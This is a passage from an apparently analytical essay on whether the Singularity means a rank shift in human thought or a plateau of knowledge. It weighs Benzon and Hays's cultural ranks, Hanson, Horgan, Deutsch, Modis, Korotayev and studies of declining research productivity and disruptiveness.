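Benzon calls a rank shift a singularity because, like the event in Ulam's sentence, it leads to a life that people could not have pictured beforehand. He writes that our ancestors in the ninth century could not have imagined a steam locomotive, and those in the nineteenth could not have imagined the Internet. They lacked the concepts needed to describe these inventions. When locomotives appeared, people called them iron horses, and later they called the car a horseless carriage. Such phrases describe a new thing in an old framework. They are useful up to a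 point, but they don't explain how an engine works well enough for anyone to repair one.

Szabo used earlier unforeseen changes to argue against the Singularity. Benzon instead concludes from them that there have been several singularities. His use of the word requires no superhuman mind, so it is closer to Ulam's than Vinge's is. In a guide to the theory, Benzon writes that the event Kurzweil calls the Singularity would be one more transition of this type, to another rank.

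Benzon adds that these singularities have no hard edges and are easiest to see in retrospect. "Cannot imagine" is therefore a little strong. In 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that Charles Babbage's unbuilt calculating engine might one day compose music, as computers now do. But she could not have described a society in which nearly everyone carries a computer. His claim is more believable for whole ways of life than for single inventions.

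### The fifth rank

Benzon and Hays started with five ranks. *Table of Cultural Ranks from August1981, A Five-Fold View* (2026) reproduces an early draft with a column for each. They dropped the fifth before publishing because they could not say to their own satisfaction what it was. They called the invention behind it "metagramming", but Benzon (2020) admits in *We've run through 4 cultural ranks, are we ready for 5?* that they never worked out what metagramming might be. In that post he calls the missing ingredient "Factor Ω" and looks for it somewhere near programs that learn for themselves. The result would be computing engines that are a new kind of semi-autonomous being, but not superintelligent, and people with powerful new concepts for using them.

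Benzon was more definite about the builders in 2017. AI researchers then had two traditions to draw on: an older one, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules by hand, and a newer one, in which programs found statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Benzon thought the two had to come together. He expected researchers of the time to join them by clever engineering, and their best students to start thinking about the mechanisms that their teachers had only used as tools for thinking. Those students would take the interweaving of rules and statistics for granted. They would break away if they had to, and design new systems from the ground up, with a highly structured architecture and a way to add new concepts to it through learning. These people interest Benzon more than their machines do, and he ends by asking what they will build and what they will dream of.

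The emphasis moved again in *The ultimate import of current machine learning technology* (2025), where Benzon writes that present-day AI may well make a fifth rank possible, but that we might also get stuck. The key step would be to understand how trained models work inside. He suspects this will take new mathematics, which may then help explain the brain too. He expects more lasting benefit from those ideas than from anything AI companies sell.

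This last proposal fits the theory best. Programmers have always thought with programs, but a researcher who takes apart a trained network is thinking about a program that nobody wrote. That may not amount to a new rank, since Turing was already studying programs in general, and Benzon puts Turing's work at Rank 4. The proposal has also changed each time the technology did, from hybrids to learning engines to the insides of language models. This is understandable, because if people before a singularity can't imagine what lies beyond it, Benzon shouldn't be able to describe the fifth rank either, and he says that we will know only in retrospect when it began. But without a description, nobody can check the forecast in advance.

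### Fifty thousand, five thousand, five hundred, fifty

Benzon roughly dates the four media to 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 years ago. Each number is a tenth of the one before, which he says soon makes one wonder what started emerging five years ago.

Counting back from 2017, the date on his post, calculation emerges in 1517 and computing in 1967. The gaps between the ranks are 45,000, 4,500 and 450 years. If they go on shrinking tenfold, the fifth rank comes 45 years after the fourth, in 2012, the sixth in the middle of 2016, and the seventh about eighteen days before the end of 2016 in the same count. All the gaps from the first onwards add up to exactly 50,000 years, so infinitely many ranks arrive before the count reaches the present. If *T* is the present and *t* an earlier date, both in years, the rank is

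*R* = 1 + log₁₀(50,000/(*T* − *t*))

This gives 4 when *T* − *t* is 50 and has no finite value when *t* reaches *T*. It is a finite-time blow-up, like the hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, but the logarithm keeps *R* low until the very end. One day before *T*, the culture has only just passed Rank 8, and it must get through all the remaining ranks in the last day.

Benzon does not believe the series will continue this way. He sees nothing in the theory that rules out a fifth or sixth rank, but people have to think each one into existence, and it takes time and effort to get beyond the system of thought they grew up in. That seems right, and we can use it to estimate roughly where the series must fail. Students can grow up with their teachers' ideas and then turn against them in 45 years, but a gap of four and a half years is only about the length of a doctorate. This limit applies to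 human beings, however, and a machine that could form new frameworks might not share it.

Kelly gave a more basic reason for distrust in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Kurzweil had published a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, on which the time to the next event shrinks along a straight line. The chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it seemed to show the Singularity happening at that moment. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have shown the Singularity happening in 1800.

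Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". The chart measured time in years before the present on a logarithmic scale, and a line on such a scale can't be extended to the present because each further step to the right only divides the remaining time by ten. He is right, and the objection also applies to Benzon's table, which uses the same scale. Kurzweil also insisted that smooth growth can have abrupt effects. When the network that became the Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, hardly anyone outside a few laboratories cared, but the equally smooth growth from 10 million to 20 million changed ordinary life.

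A historian in the year 2500 could measure the same 4,500 years between writing and decimal arithmetic that Benzon does, but the choice of events may depend on when the historian lives. A scholar in 1500 using the same method could have listed speech at about 50,000 years ago, writing at 4,500, the revival of learning that Benzon calls a "little renaissance" at 500, and Gutenberg's Bible at 45. Each age is roughly a tenth of the one before, so the dates converge on 1500. We divide the recent past more finely than the distant past because we know more about it.

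Benzon would reply that printing is not a rank because it brought no new way of forming abstractions. That reply is sound if the theory's own criteria determine the dates, so those criteria are worth testing.

| Rank | Medium, years before 2017 | Process, by the 1990 paper | Years before 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Universal | 50,000, as for speech |
| 2 | 5,000 | Ancient Greece | about 2,500 |
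| 3 | 500 | Renaissance Italy | about 500 |
| 4 | 50 | Twentieth-century Europe | about 100 |

If the ranks are dated by process, the numbers fall by factors of 20, 5 and 5, or about 3 for the last factor if Darwin began the fourth rank. Even the dates for the media are imprecise. Counting from the first electronic computers, which ran in the 1940s, would put the pile-up of ranks in the early 1990s, but none happened then. Benzon's guide gives ranges of 50,000 to 100,000 years for speech and 5,000 to 10,000 for Rank 2. The ranks may well have come faster and faster, but the tenfold rule comes mostly from rounding.

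Kelly accepts that such transitions happen. In the same essay he calls language and writing singularities of a sort, but says that the people who went through them would have noticed only a continuous path. He imagines a caveman who announces at the campfire that they are all talking, and whose friends ask whether he has been drinking. Kelly came quite close to Benzon's view in 2026, when he conceded to a reader of his newsletter that he had confused fast growth with a change of phase, and that a change of phase could come any day.

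### Stages, and the Vai

Anthropologists distrust theories that arrange cultures in stages, partly because the people who propose them tend to rank their own culture highest. Benzon denies that our culture is the highest stage or that further progress is certain, and he and Hays do not attribute the ranks to biology. The evidence is a harder problem. No one can observe how people thought 50,000 years ago, so Benzon infers it from peoples without writing whom anthropologists have studied in modern times, much as a biologist reconstructs an extinct animal from its living relatives. But those peoples have had as long a history as everyone else. Andrea Bender, Larissa Mendoza Straffon and their colleagues argue that models which simply read present abilities back into the past need revision, according to the University of Bergen's *a call for new perspectives on cognitive evolution*. In *Dual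 Role of Culture*, they write that culture has made people think in different ways from the start. They would compare many living cultures, either to filter out the differences and find what all people share or to reconstruct how ways of thinking branched.

Benzon also cites the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who found less sophisticated moral concepts in preliterate societies. Kohlberg scored people on how they justified their answers to hypothetical dilemmas. Schools teach this kind of talk, so the scores may measure schooling as much as moral thought.

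The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of writing from those of school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) they studied the Vai of Liberia, who have had their own script since the early nineteenth century. People learned it at home from a friend or relative and used it mainly for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, others learned English at school, and many could not read at all. Readers of the Vai script generally did no better than non-readers at sorting objects into categories or solving logical puzzles, which suggests that writing by itself does not make people think more abstractly. School made more difference, above all to how well people could explain their answers. Learning to read a script had narrower effects. Vai readers were better at understanding speech broken into syllables and at explaining a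 board game to someone who could not see it, and students of the Qur'an were better at recalling lists that grew by one word at a time.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that literacy gives an individual a Rank 2 mind. Whether it refutes Benzon and Hays is less clear, because their ranks belong to cultures and took centuries to form, while the Vai script was about 150 years old and nobody used it to write philosophy. Still, the result suggests that what people do with writing and where they learn it matter at least as much as having it. The theory barely addresses these factors. In *Lecture Three*, Benzon (2023) notes that one might also consider the social mechanisms that support the cognitive ones, and that the 1990 essay does not discuss them.

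*Cultural Ranks Revisited* (2026), a later restatement that ChatGPT wrote as a summary of a discussion with Benzon, avoids some of these problems but makes the theory harder to test. It describes ranks as "emergent stability regimes, not stages", so a rank may emerge in a few people long before it becomes normal. In 1559, Elizabeth I answered the demand that she marry by saying that she was already married to the kingdom of England. The post classifies this as Rank 3 self-command because she separated her own wishes and fears from her actions as queen, though England as a whole had not yet reached that rank. The framers of the United States Constitution likewise relied on citizens who could tell a person from an office, before there were many. People still find this hard, which the post also presents as something the theory predicts. But if success and failure both fit the theory, neither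 is evidence for it. The theory would need to predict how long a rank takes to spread, or among whom.

### Telling a rank from its achievements

The theory explains a culture's achievements by how its people think. Testing it requires evidence of how they thought that doesn't come from those achievements. Hays did not always keep the two separate. In an extract from his book on technology that Benzon posted as *Knowledge* (2018), he argues that technology changes so widely and deeply between ranks that the changes seem inexplicable unless thinking had changed too. That may be so, but if we infer the change in thinking from the technology, we can't then use it as evidence of what caused the technology.

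Benzon's account of Rome shows the difficulty. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok had asked why the Romans, with their watermills and large workshops, had no industrial revolution, and suggested the lack of a printing press as a reason. Benzon answers in *Why didn't Rome have an industrial revolution?* (2025) that the Romans could not conceive of a clockwork universe. He thinks people who believe that spirits cause the wind are unlikely to experiment with engines. He and Claude, which he used to work through the question, agree that settling it would require reading Roman treatises to see whether the writers explained machines by general principles or only described one device after another. Lists of Roman inventions would not be enough.

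That is the right kind of test, but some of the evidence goes against Benzon. Greek craftsmen of the second or first century BC built the Antikythera mechanism, a box of bronze gears that showed the positions of the sun and moon and predicted eclipses. In the first century BC the Roman poet Lucretius wrote of the *machina mundi*, the machine of the world, though he may have meant a structure rather than something that runs. Benzon could reply that these were exceptions, and that a rank depends on what many people do routinely. The best evidence would then be what ordinary schools taught. Marrou's finding about Hellenistic arithmetic is evidence of this sort, and more of it would strengthen the theory.

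Another candidate is energy, which can be estimated without knowing what people thought. In *Effects of energy increase in technological evolution* (2019), Hays connects a greater flow of energy through a society with more goods, more education, longer lives, different government and, in the long run, different modes of cognition. Here energy helps to change thinking, whereas in the other extract new thinking explains the technology. Both can be true, as in Benzon and Hays's view that mind and culture evolve together. But then a rise in energy use can't by itself show that a new rank has begun.

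It is also doubtful that there are just four ranks. Mathematicians turn tools into objects all the time. They used functions to describe curves, later treated functions as points in a space, and later still studied the relations between kinds of space. Each step fits the sentence about new thinkers and old ones, but together they span at most two ranks. To get four, Benzon and Hays have to count only steps that changed a whole culture, and they identify these largely by what the culture did afterward. Benzon acknowledges in his guide that much of the work describes the ranks without explaining what causes a culture to move from one to the next.

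### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has a list of past transitions that avoids this problem, because he defines a transition by a jump in the growth rate of the world economy. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* gives his estimates. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. If another jump of that size came, Hanson wrote, an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slightly slower range, from three weeks to three months.)

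Hanson's list has hardly anything in common with Benzon's. It omits writing and decimal arithmetic, and it omits computers because they have not yet produced a jump in growth. The Foresight essay suggests a connection between the two lists, in which each jump began with a change in how people handle information and continued with its physical consequences. Printing and science came before industry, and computers and the Internet would come before the next jump. The pattern fits farming poorly because people planted crops thousands of years before they could write. The essay therefore has to count cave paintings and tally marks as a kind of early writing.

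The same mathematical problem arises here as in the tenfold series. The industrial economy has already lasted for about as many doublings as the farming economy did. If every mode of growth lasts for the same number of doublings, and each mode doubles a hundred times faster than the last, then a mode that lasts 150 years is followed by one of 18 months and then one of five or six days. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than 152 years. The Foresight essay therefore has the jumps shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would bring the doubling time down to one year, and assumes that later jumps would level off. Either pattern is based on only two jumps, which is very little evidence.

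Hanson's definition has a great advantage over Benzon's because it can be publicly proven wrong. If the world economy began to double every year, economists would notice even if they disagreed about the cause. But an economy can grow faster without anyone thinking differently, if machines make more of the same things. A new framework may also take a long time to make anyone richer. By the theory's own dates, three centuries passed between Renaissance arithmetic and the steam-powered factory.

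## What a plateau of knowledge could mean

*Stagnation and Beyond* (2019), a post on Benzon's blog New Savanna, introduces a paper about why new ideas are now so much harder to find. It opens by running together the two remarks from Ulam's essay on von Neumann, that the present curiosities in science may cease and that history seems to be nearing a singularity. In a post about stagnation, the remarks suggest that the Singularity will be a plateau of knowledge, though Benzon doesn't make that claim. In *Redefining the Coming Singularity* he uses the word for the passage to a new way of thinking, which is more like a climb. Several accounts of progress could still be read as leading to a plateau, and how well that reading fits them depends on what levels off and why.

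"Plateau" can stand for at least four claims.

| Claim | What levels off | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New level of thought | Nothing has to | People routinely use ideas that the old framework expresses only crudely | The new results translate into the old terms without loss |
| Consolidation | Basic new ideas, while people spread and apply the ones they have | A later climb, with new basic ideas | Basic ideas keep coming at the old rate all along |
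| Exhaustion | Discovery, because little is left to find or within reach | Better tools, minds and incentives bring no basic discoveries | A discovery that changes the basic picture |
| Saturation | One measured quantity, as it nears a ceiling | Growth slows near a level that someone named beforehand | Growth continues well past that level |

Consolidation and exhaustion are hard to tell apart during a plateau because both would look like decades of filling in details. Only a later return to faster growth would show that the plateau had been consolidation. Since there is no deadline for that return, no plateau, however long, would rule out consolidation.

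### Benzon's landing between two climbs

In his 2020 post on a possible fifth rank, Benzon describes each rank as a growth curve that rises and then flattens. Rank 4 began in the late nineteenth century with evolutionary biology and statistical thermodynamics, which explains heat by the average behaviour of huge numbers of molecules. The Rank 4 curve rose until the 1950s. Benzon places all development of computing since then on the plateau, where people built Rank 4 thinking into their culture, economy and politics. Artificial intelligence spans the plateau and the start of the next climb, which may or may not have begun.

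On this account, the new level and the consolidation are the same plateau, which follows one rise and precedes the next. The account also reverses the idea of the Singularity as a coming plateau. If singularities are rank shifts, we have been on a plateau for some seventy years, and the next singularity would end it.

The 2019 paper explains why growth in knowledge should level off. A set of intellectual tools gives people access to what Benzon calls a phenomenal world, the things they can notice and study with those tools. Each world is limited, so discoveries become rarer as people explore more of it. Better tools open another world, and New Savanna gives no reason to think that the number of worlds is finite. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen had offered two metaphors for science, the exploration of a limited territory and an endless frontier. Benzon in effect accepts both, since each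 territory is limited but people can make tools to reach another.

Benzon's dates are a problem. He connects the plateau with the economic stagnation that the economist Tyler Cowen described in 2011, but Cowen dates its start to about 1973. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, faster than in most periods since, and most of those years fall within Benzon's plateau. Benzon could reply that basic ideas take decades to reach the economy, which would explain the productivity figures. But it would not explain the discoveries made when the climb had supposedly ended or was about to end. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s, and physicists proposed quarks in 1964.

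Benzon has since given a more specific estimate of how long the next climb might take. New Savanna's *Brave New World* (2026) compares the arrival of language models in late 2022 to Columbus's landing in the Caribbean in 1492. Lewis and Clark did not cross North America to the Pacific until 1805. Benzon expects people to explore the new continent much faster, but thinks in terms of 30 years or more. This is a sensible guess about how long it takes to build a science, though it means nobody could treat the lack of a fifth rank as evidence against his view before the 2050s.

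### Stent, Horgan and the end of discovery

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave an early version of the case for exhaustion in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He argued that some sciences, such as geography and anatomy, have a limited subject and eventually finish with it. He also thought that progress brings comfort, and that comfort weakens the drive that produced the progress. He did not take the speed of science as a sign that it would last. If a field has a fixed number of things to find, and the number found doubles every twenty years, then half of them are found in the last twenty years, and discovery is fastest just before the field is exhausted.

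Stent's account of exhaustion comes closest to a singularity that is also a plateau, because in it knowledge grows faster and faster until it stops growing. The economist Charles Jones, whom New Savanna quotes, allows for this possibility too. He writes that discovery "may accelerate right up until the end, and then end", in which case the acceleration would give us no warning.

Stent's book prompted a better-known one by the science journalist John Horgan, according to a review of Horgan's book (Evangelicals Now, *The End of Science*, 1998). Horgan (1996) expects no final rush. In *The end of science*, he argues that scientists have already mapped reality from quarks to galaxies and assembled a true account of how the universe, life and human beings arose. He expects further research to add details, with diminishing returns. He thinks applied science can continue for a long time, but that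 lasers and transistors confirm quantum mechanics rather than replace it.

Ambitious scientists who want more than details turn to what Horgan calls ironic science, which offers interesting points of view but can't converge on the truth because nobody can test it. His main example is superstring theory, which holds that matter and even space consist of tiny vibrating strings. Physicists would need a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around to probe them directly.

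Critics of Horgan most often answer that physicists also thought they were finished a century earlier, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, Horgan replies that physicists of the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms exist, and that one century of rapid progress doesn't show that progress is permanent. His history is slightly oversimplified, because Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel prize, said in 1894 that physicists had probably established most of the grand underlying principles. Horgan's logic is right, but it also implies that a few decades without a revolution do not show that revolutions are over.

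Horgan infers that the basic account will last because it is true, but a true account can still leave out something large. In 1998, two years after his book, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They now attribute this to "dark energy", which they do not understand and which makes up about two thirds of the universe's energy. In March 2025, researchers on the DESI galaxy survey reported signs that dark energy is weakening over time. The signal was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova data used, and physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery. Horgan can treat the 1998 discovery as an addition to the big bang theory. But if an addition that large doesn't count against his view, it is hard to say what would, other than finding that the universe did not expand at all.

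In Backreaction's *Book review* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder writes that Horgan's thesis could mean either that scientists have found everything there is to find or that human minds cannot go further. A superintelligence would have nothing to discover in the first case, but in the second it could continue past the human plateau. Superstrings suggest a third case, in which there is more to find and we could understand it, but nobody can build the instrument needed to find it.

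### Benzon's reply to Horgan

*Horgan's The End of Science, a reconsideration, Part 5* (New Savanna, 2021) repeats and extends Benzon's 1997 review of Horgan's book. Benzon accepts that human thought has limits but argues that biology and culture together set those limits. People can now do calculus with brains that have not changed in thousands of years, because earlier generations invented new ways of thinking and taught them to their children. If culture has moved the limit before, it may do so again.

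He also adopts the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion to Horgan that physics as we know it might turn out to be like Greek science, "an interesting beginning" that missed the main point. If so, something else would begin when physics as we know it ended.

In 1918 Oswald Spengler described science as moving in cycles, with periods of discovery followed by periods in which knowledge hardens. Horgan calls even that gloomy picture too optimistic, because science moves in a line, and people can discover the periodic table or the structure of DNA only once. Each discovery can indeed be made only once, but that doesn't limit how many discoveries there are. Chemists kept the periodic table that Dmitri Mendeleev published in 1869, and in the 1920s they learned from quantum mechanics why it has the rows it has.

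In *A Talk by John Horgan*, Horgan also complains that scientists who hope for a new paradigm start to sound like people who think science invents its truths. This objection would be fair to anyone who believed that we could make any world we liked by adopting a new framework. Benzon says that the mind constructs its knowledge, but he also insists that the world is independent of us and that this is why learning about it takes so much effort.

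Benzon's argument is strongest against the claim that our minds have reached their limit. It is weaker against the claim that little is left to find, and it doesn't help physicists who need an accelerator larger than the solar system. He also weakens it by treating pessimism about science as a good sign. New Savanna's *Horgan's The End of Science, a reconsideration, Part 1* (2021) repeats his 1997 suggestion that Horgan's book is evidence of a new worldview emerging, because those who think science is ending are heirs to an old worldview that is in ruins. But people would also write such books if science really were ending.

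The 2021 account also returns to Benzon's point that people need time to get beyond the ideas they grew up with. A long plateau might therefore mean only that people are still mastering the old ideas.

About thirty years after the book, Horgan told Flux in an interview that science was in worse shape than he had expected, but that a few things made him hope for revolutionary advances. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, he says that his gloomy book was not gloomy enough. That remark was prompted by the files on Jeffrey Epstein, so it reflects his view of how scientists behave more than his view of how much they have left to discover.

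### Deutsch's case that knowledge has no ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch rejects exhaustion altogether. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) runs roughly as follows.

1. Anything that the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable by someone with the right knowledge.
2. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses.
3. A human mind, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other mind can, so no explanation is beyond it in principle.
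4. Every solution raises new problems.
5. So knowledge can grow without end.

Deutsch defends the opening premise by arguing that if some change were impossible however much we knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and so a law. The premise about minds, which comes from Turing's discovery that one machine can imitate any other, also counts against a superintelligence that differs from us in kind. On Deutsch's view, a machine could think faster and remember more, but people with suitable aids could understand anything it could. He therefore rejects both a final plateau and a Singularity after which we could never understand the world.

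The argument depends heavily on the words "given enough time and memory". For practical purposes, an explanation that would take a person a million years to follow is beyond us. The last premise also doesn't show that the new problems are as important as the old ones, so Horgan could accept that questions in general never run out and still say that the great ones have run out.

Knowledge can plateau even if it has no ceiling. Suppose that the first discovery in some field takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The discoveries never run out, but the first ten take 1,023 years and the eleventh takes another 1,024. Someone born 1,100 years after the start would live and die without seeing one. People who complain of stagnation are talking about how fast knowledge is growing, which Deutsch's argument about how far it can go doesn't address.

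### Modis, Korotayev and the year 2029

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, bases his argument on the shape of growth rather than the nature of knowledge. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that exponential growth in any real process is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve. He defines the "knee" of an exponential as the stage where it begins to look explosive, and calculates that the knee comes no more than about 13 percent of the way to the ceiling.

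A figure like this makes sense because a logistic curve that has reached some fraction of its ceiling lies below its original exponential by the same fraction. Nobody would notice the 1 percent gap at 1 percent of the ceiling, but good data would reveal the 13 percent gap at 13 percent.

Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, concludes that growth after the knee can add only about one order of magnitude. The 13 percent figure alone does not support this conclusion, because it is an upper limit on how far up the curve we are and so sets only a minimum for the growth that remains. A quantity at 13 percent of its ceiling still has to grow 7.7-fold to reach it, and one at 1 percent has to grow a hundredfold. To get a factor of about ten, Modis has to place the knee where the curve visibly starts to depart from an exponential, and a quantity that has not started to do so could have any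 ceiling. Even a tenfold increase is large, and a world economy ten times its present size would satisfy many people who use the word "singularity" loosely.

Modis also points to slowdowns that have already occurred, such as the end of exponential growth in American GDP. But Kurzweil has long responded to S-curve arguments by saying that a new technology starts its own curve as the old one flattens, as transistors did after vacuum tubes, so the whole series keeps rising. Benzon's ranks follow the same pattern on a larger scale.

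Testing the series as a whole requires a list of its major steps. Modis made one in 2002 by combining thirteen accounts of cosmic and human history, including his own. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he fitted an S-curve to these steps and found that change was fastest around 1990.

Andrey Korotayev, who works on mathematical models of history in Moscow, fitted a different curve to the same list. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, borrows a step from the physicist Alexander Panov, who divided one year by the time to the next milestone to get a yearly rate of change. The rate *y* in year *t* then follows

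*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

This gives a rate of about one major shift per century in 1829 and about one per thousand years in the year 29. The rate has no finite value in 2029. Panov's list, which he compiled independently, puts that date at 2027, as does the hyperbola von Foerster's team fitted to world population.

The fit has an *R*² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. The data run from billions of years ago to the twentieth century, on scales where each step is a factor of ten, so doubling the last gap on the list would lower *R*² by about a thousandth at most. The high *R*² is therefore strong evidence about the long-term trend but almost none about the past thirty years. This is why the same list can support both a peak in 1990 and acceleration until 2029.

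More recent years can help decide between them. Korotayev's yearly rates add up to about three major shifts for the whole twentieth century and more than five between 2000 and the end of 2026, each of which should be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Generative AI may be one, but it is hard to name four others. Modis set a bolder test in 2012, when he wrote that continued exponential change would require more milestones in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. Nothing like that happened, even on a generous view of AI. But by Korotayev's formula, 2025 should have brought only about 0.6 of a milestone, so Modis's test does not apply to the hyperbola.

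Korotayev thinks the date more probably marks an inflection point, after which global development slows in the long run, and does not expect the rate to become infinite. Korotayev (2023) keeps the date at 2027 to 2029. The formula contains no inflection, because a hyperbola only gets steeper until it breaks down. It shows that something must change before 2029, but working out what comes next requires other evidence, such as the slowdown in world population growth since the 1960s.

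This is the closest any of these writers comes to identifying the Singularity with a plateau, though it isn't quite that. Growth is fastest at an inflection point, and on a symmetric S-curve half of all growth is still to come. Someone alive in 2029 would be at the steepest part of the curve, and later generations would reach the plateau. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, asks whether global technology will slow down after an inflection, as single technologies do, and what kind of society would result.

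In *Beyond the Plateau*, Willems suggests that the plateau may instead come before any singularity, as physical limits, rising costs and slow permits flatten progress. He adds that we may be unable to get past this plateau, and so never reach the Singularity.

### What a discovery costs

The main evidence that something is levelling off comes from economists. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) how much progress each researcher produces. They divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers, then divided the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, by that number.

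Across the American economy, research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years. The eighteenfold fall for computer chips comes from the same study. For new drugs, productivity fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014.

Part of the decline follows from defining productivity by a growth rate. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre every year. That is 4 percent growth when the yield is 50 bushels but 1 percent when it is 200, so the team's measured productivity falls to a quarter even though it adds as much grain each year as before. This doesn't explain the figure for drugs, where the economists counted new drugs instead of measuring a growth rate.

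But even a real rise in the effort needed per discovery does not show that knowledge is running out. Suppose one field has exactly 100 things to find, and researchers search at random, often rediscovering old ones. Another field never runs out, but the effort per discovery doubles every 50 discoveries. In both fields, the 51st discovery takes twice as much effort as the first. In the finite field, this is because half of the searches find something already known. Up to that point, the effort required is too similar to tell the fields apart. The difference becomes clear only near the end of the finite field, where the 91st discovery takes ten times as much effort as the first, compared with 3.5 times in the endless field.

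In his 2019 paper, Benzon examined two of Bloom's cases and found reasons for the rising cost of research that are unrelated to exhaustion. As chips shrink, different physical effects become important, so engineers have to rework their methods at each new scale. Drug researchers search an enormous space of molecules in which the useful ones are rare and scattered irregularly. He calls the result the cost of learning more about a world not set up to suit us.

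New Savanna (2020) returns to the subject after Benzon came across a 1992 article by the economist Paul Romer, who used a toy model to show how ideas are distributed. For example, one can choose about 10^30 different mixtures from 100 chemicals, ignoring the proportions. A laboratory that tested a billion of them every second would need almost 3,000 times the age of the universe to test them all. If good mixtures are scarce and nothing indicates where they are, each will be very hard to find, and there may still be more of them than anyone could ever use.

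Other explanations concern how people do research. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame the practice of judging scientists by citation counts. Work on an established topic collects citations quickly, while an exploratory project may fail and collect none, so scientists stay close to what others are doing. If that is the cause, changing the rewards would lead to some of the discoveries now being missed, which would be impossible if there were nothing left to discover.

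*The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) mentions ageing researchers, the longer training needed to reach the frontier of knowledge, and the larger teams needed to advance it as causes of falling research productivity. These causes will not go away by themselves, but they concern human careers. A machine trained on the whole literature does not need years of study to catch up. Research productivity could therefore fall for a century and recover within a few years, without any change in what is left to discover.

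### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Cost per discovery is a poor guide to whether the discoveries are important. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure importance using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They call a paper disruptive if it leads later researchers to stop citing the work that came before it. To score a paper, they take all the later papers that cite it, its sources, or both. They subtract the number that cite both from the number that cite only the paper, and divide by the total. If 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the sources, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper entirely replaced its sources in later citations, and −1 means that every later paper cites them together.

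Average scores five years after publication fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010 for drug and medical patents. In *Huge Study Confirms Science Ending! (Sort Of)*, Horgan takes the decline as support for his view that there are a limited number of truths to uncover.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues found a serious problem in the data. If the database lists no sources for a paper, the paper automatically scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be recorded as citing its sources. Such gaps are much more common in old records. Suppose papers with recorded sources always average 0.02. If 10 percent of early papers and 1 percent of later ones have no recorded sources, the overall average falls by three quarters, from 0.118 to 0.03, even though scientists have not changed. Holst's team concluded that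 errors of this kind produced most of the reported decline. Funk, Park and Leahey replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they remove the papers without sources. Lists of sources have also grown longer, which lowers a paper's score by making later papers more likely to cite one of its sources. The decline may well be real, but its size is still in dispute.

Even the original figures don't fit well with the idea that discoveries are running out. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed roughly constant, while the total number of papers grew enormously. If 100 papers out of 10,000 are highly disruptive in one year and 100 out of a million in another, the share has fallen a hundredfold but the number is the same. Chollet noticed something similar in physics: resources grew exponentially, yet progress from 1940 to 1990 was no greater than from 1890 to 1940. It is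 disappointing that steady progress takes more and more resources, but if discoveries were running out, there should be fewer big ones each year.

The extra papers may be part of the problem. James Evans, a professor at the University of Chicago, argues that scientists who face a flood of papers keep citing the same few, so new work has less chance of displacing them. AI could make this worse. In January 2026, Evans and colleagues reported in *Nature*, based on about 41 million papers, that scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5 percent. Most of those papers predate the AI systems that made new mathematics in 2026, so the study covers AI as a tool for working through large amounts of data.

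Those mathematics results change the argument about how hard discoveries are to make. When a problem resists people for decades and then takes a machine a few hours, its difficulty depended on who was searching as well as on the field. The results do not refute Horgan, who was writing about the basic picture of the universe and could say that a proof of an old conjecture fills in a detail. Willems argued in 2025 that even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave most technology unchanged, because engineers already build on the assumption that it is true. Physics would be a harder test of whether a field is exhausted, because a machine may produce a better theory than superstrings in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the experiment to test it.

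## Knowledge held by groups of people and machines

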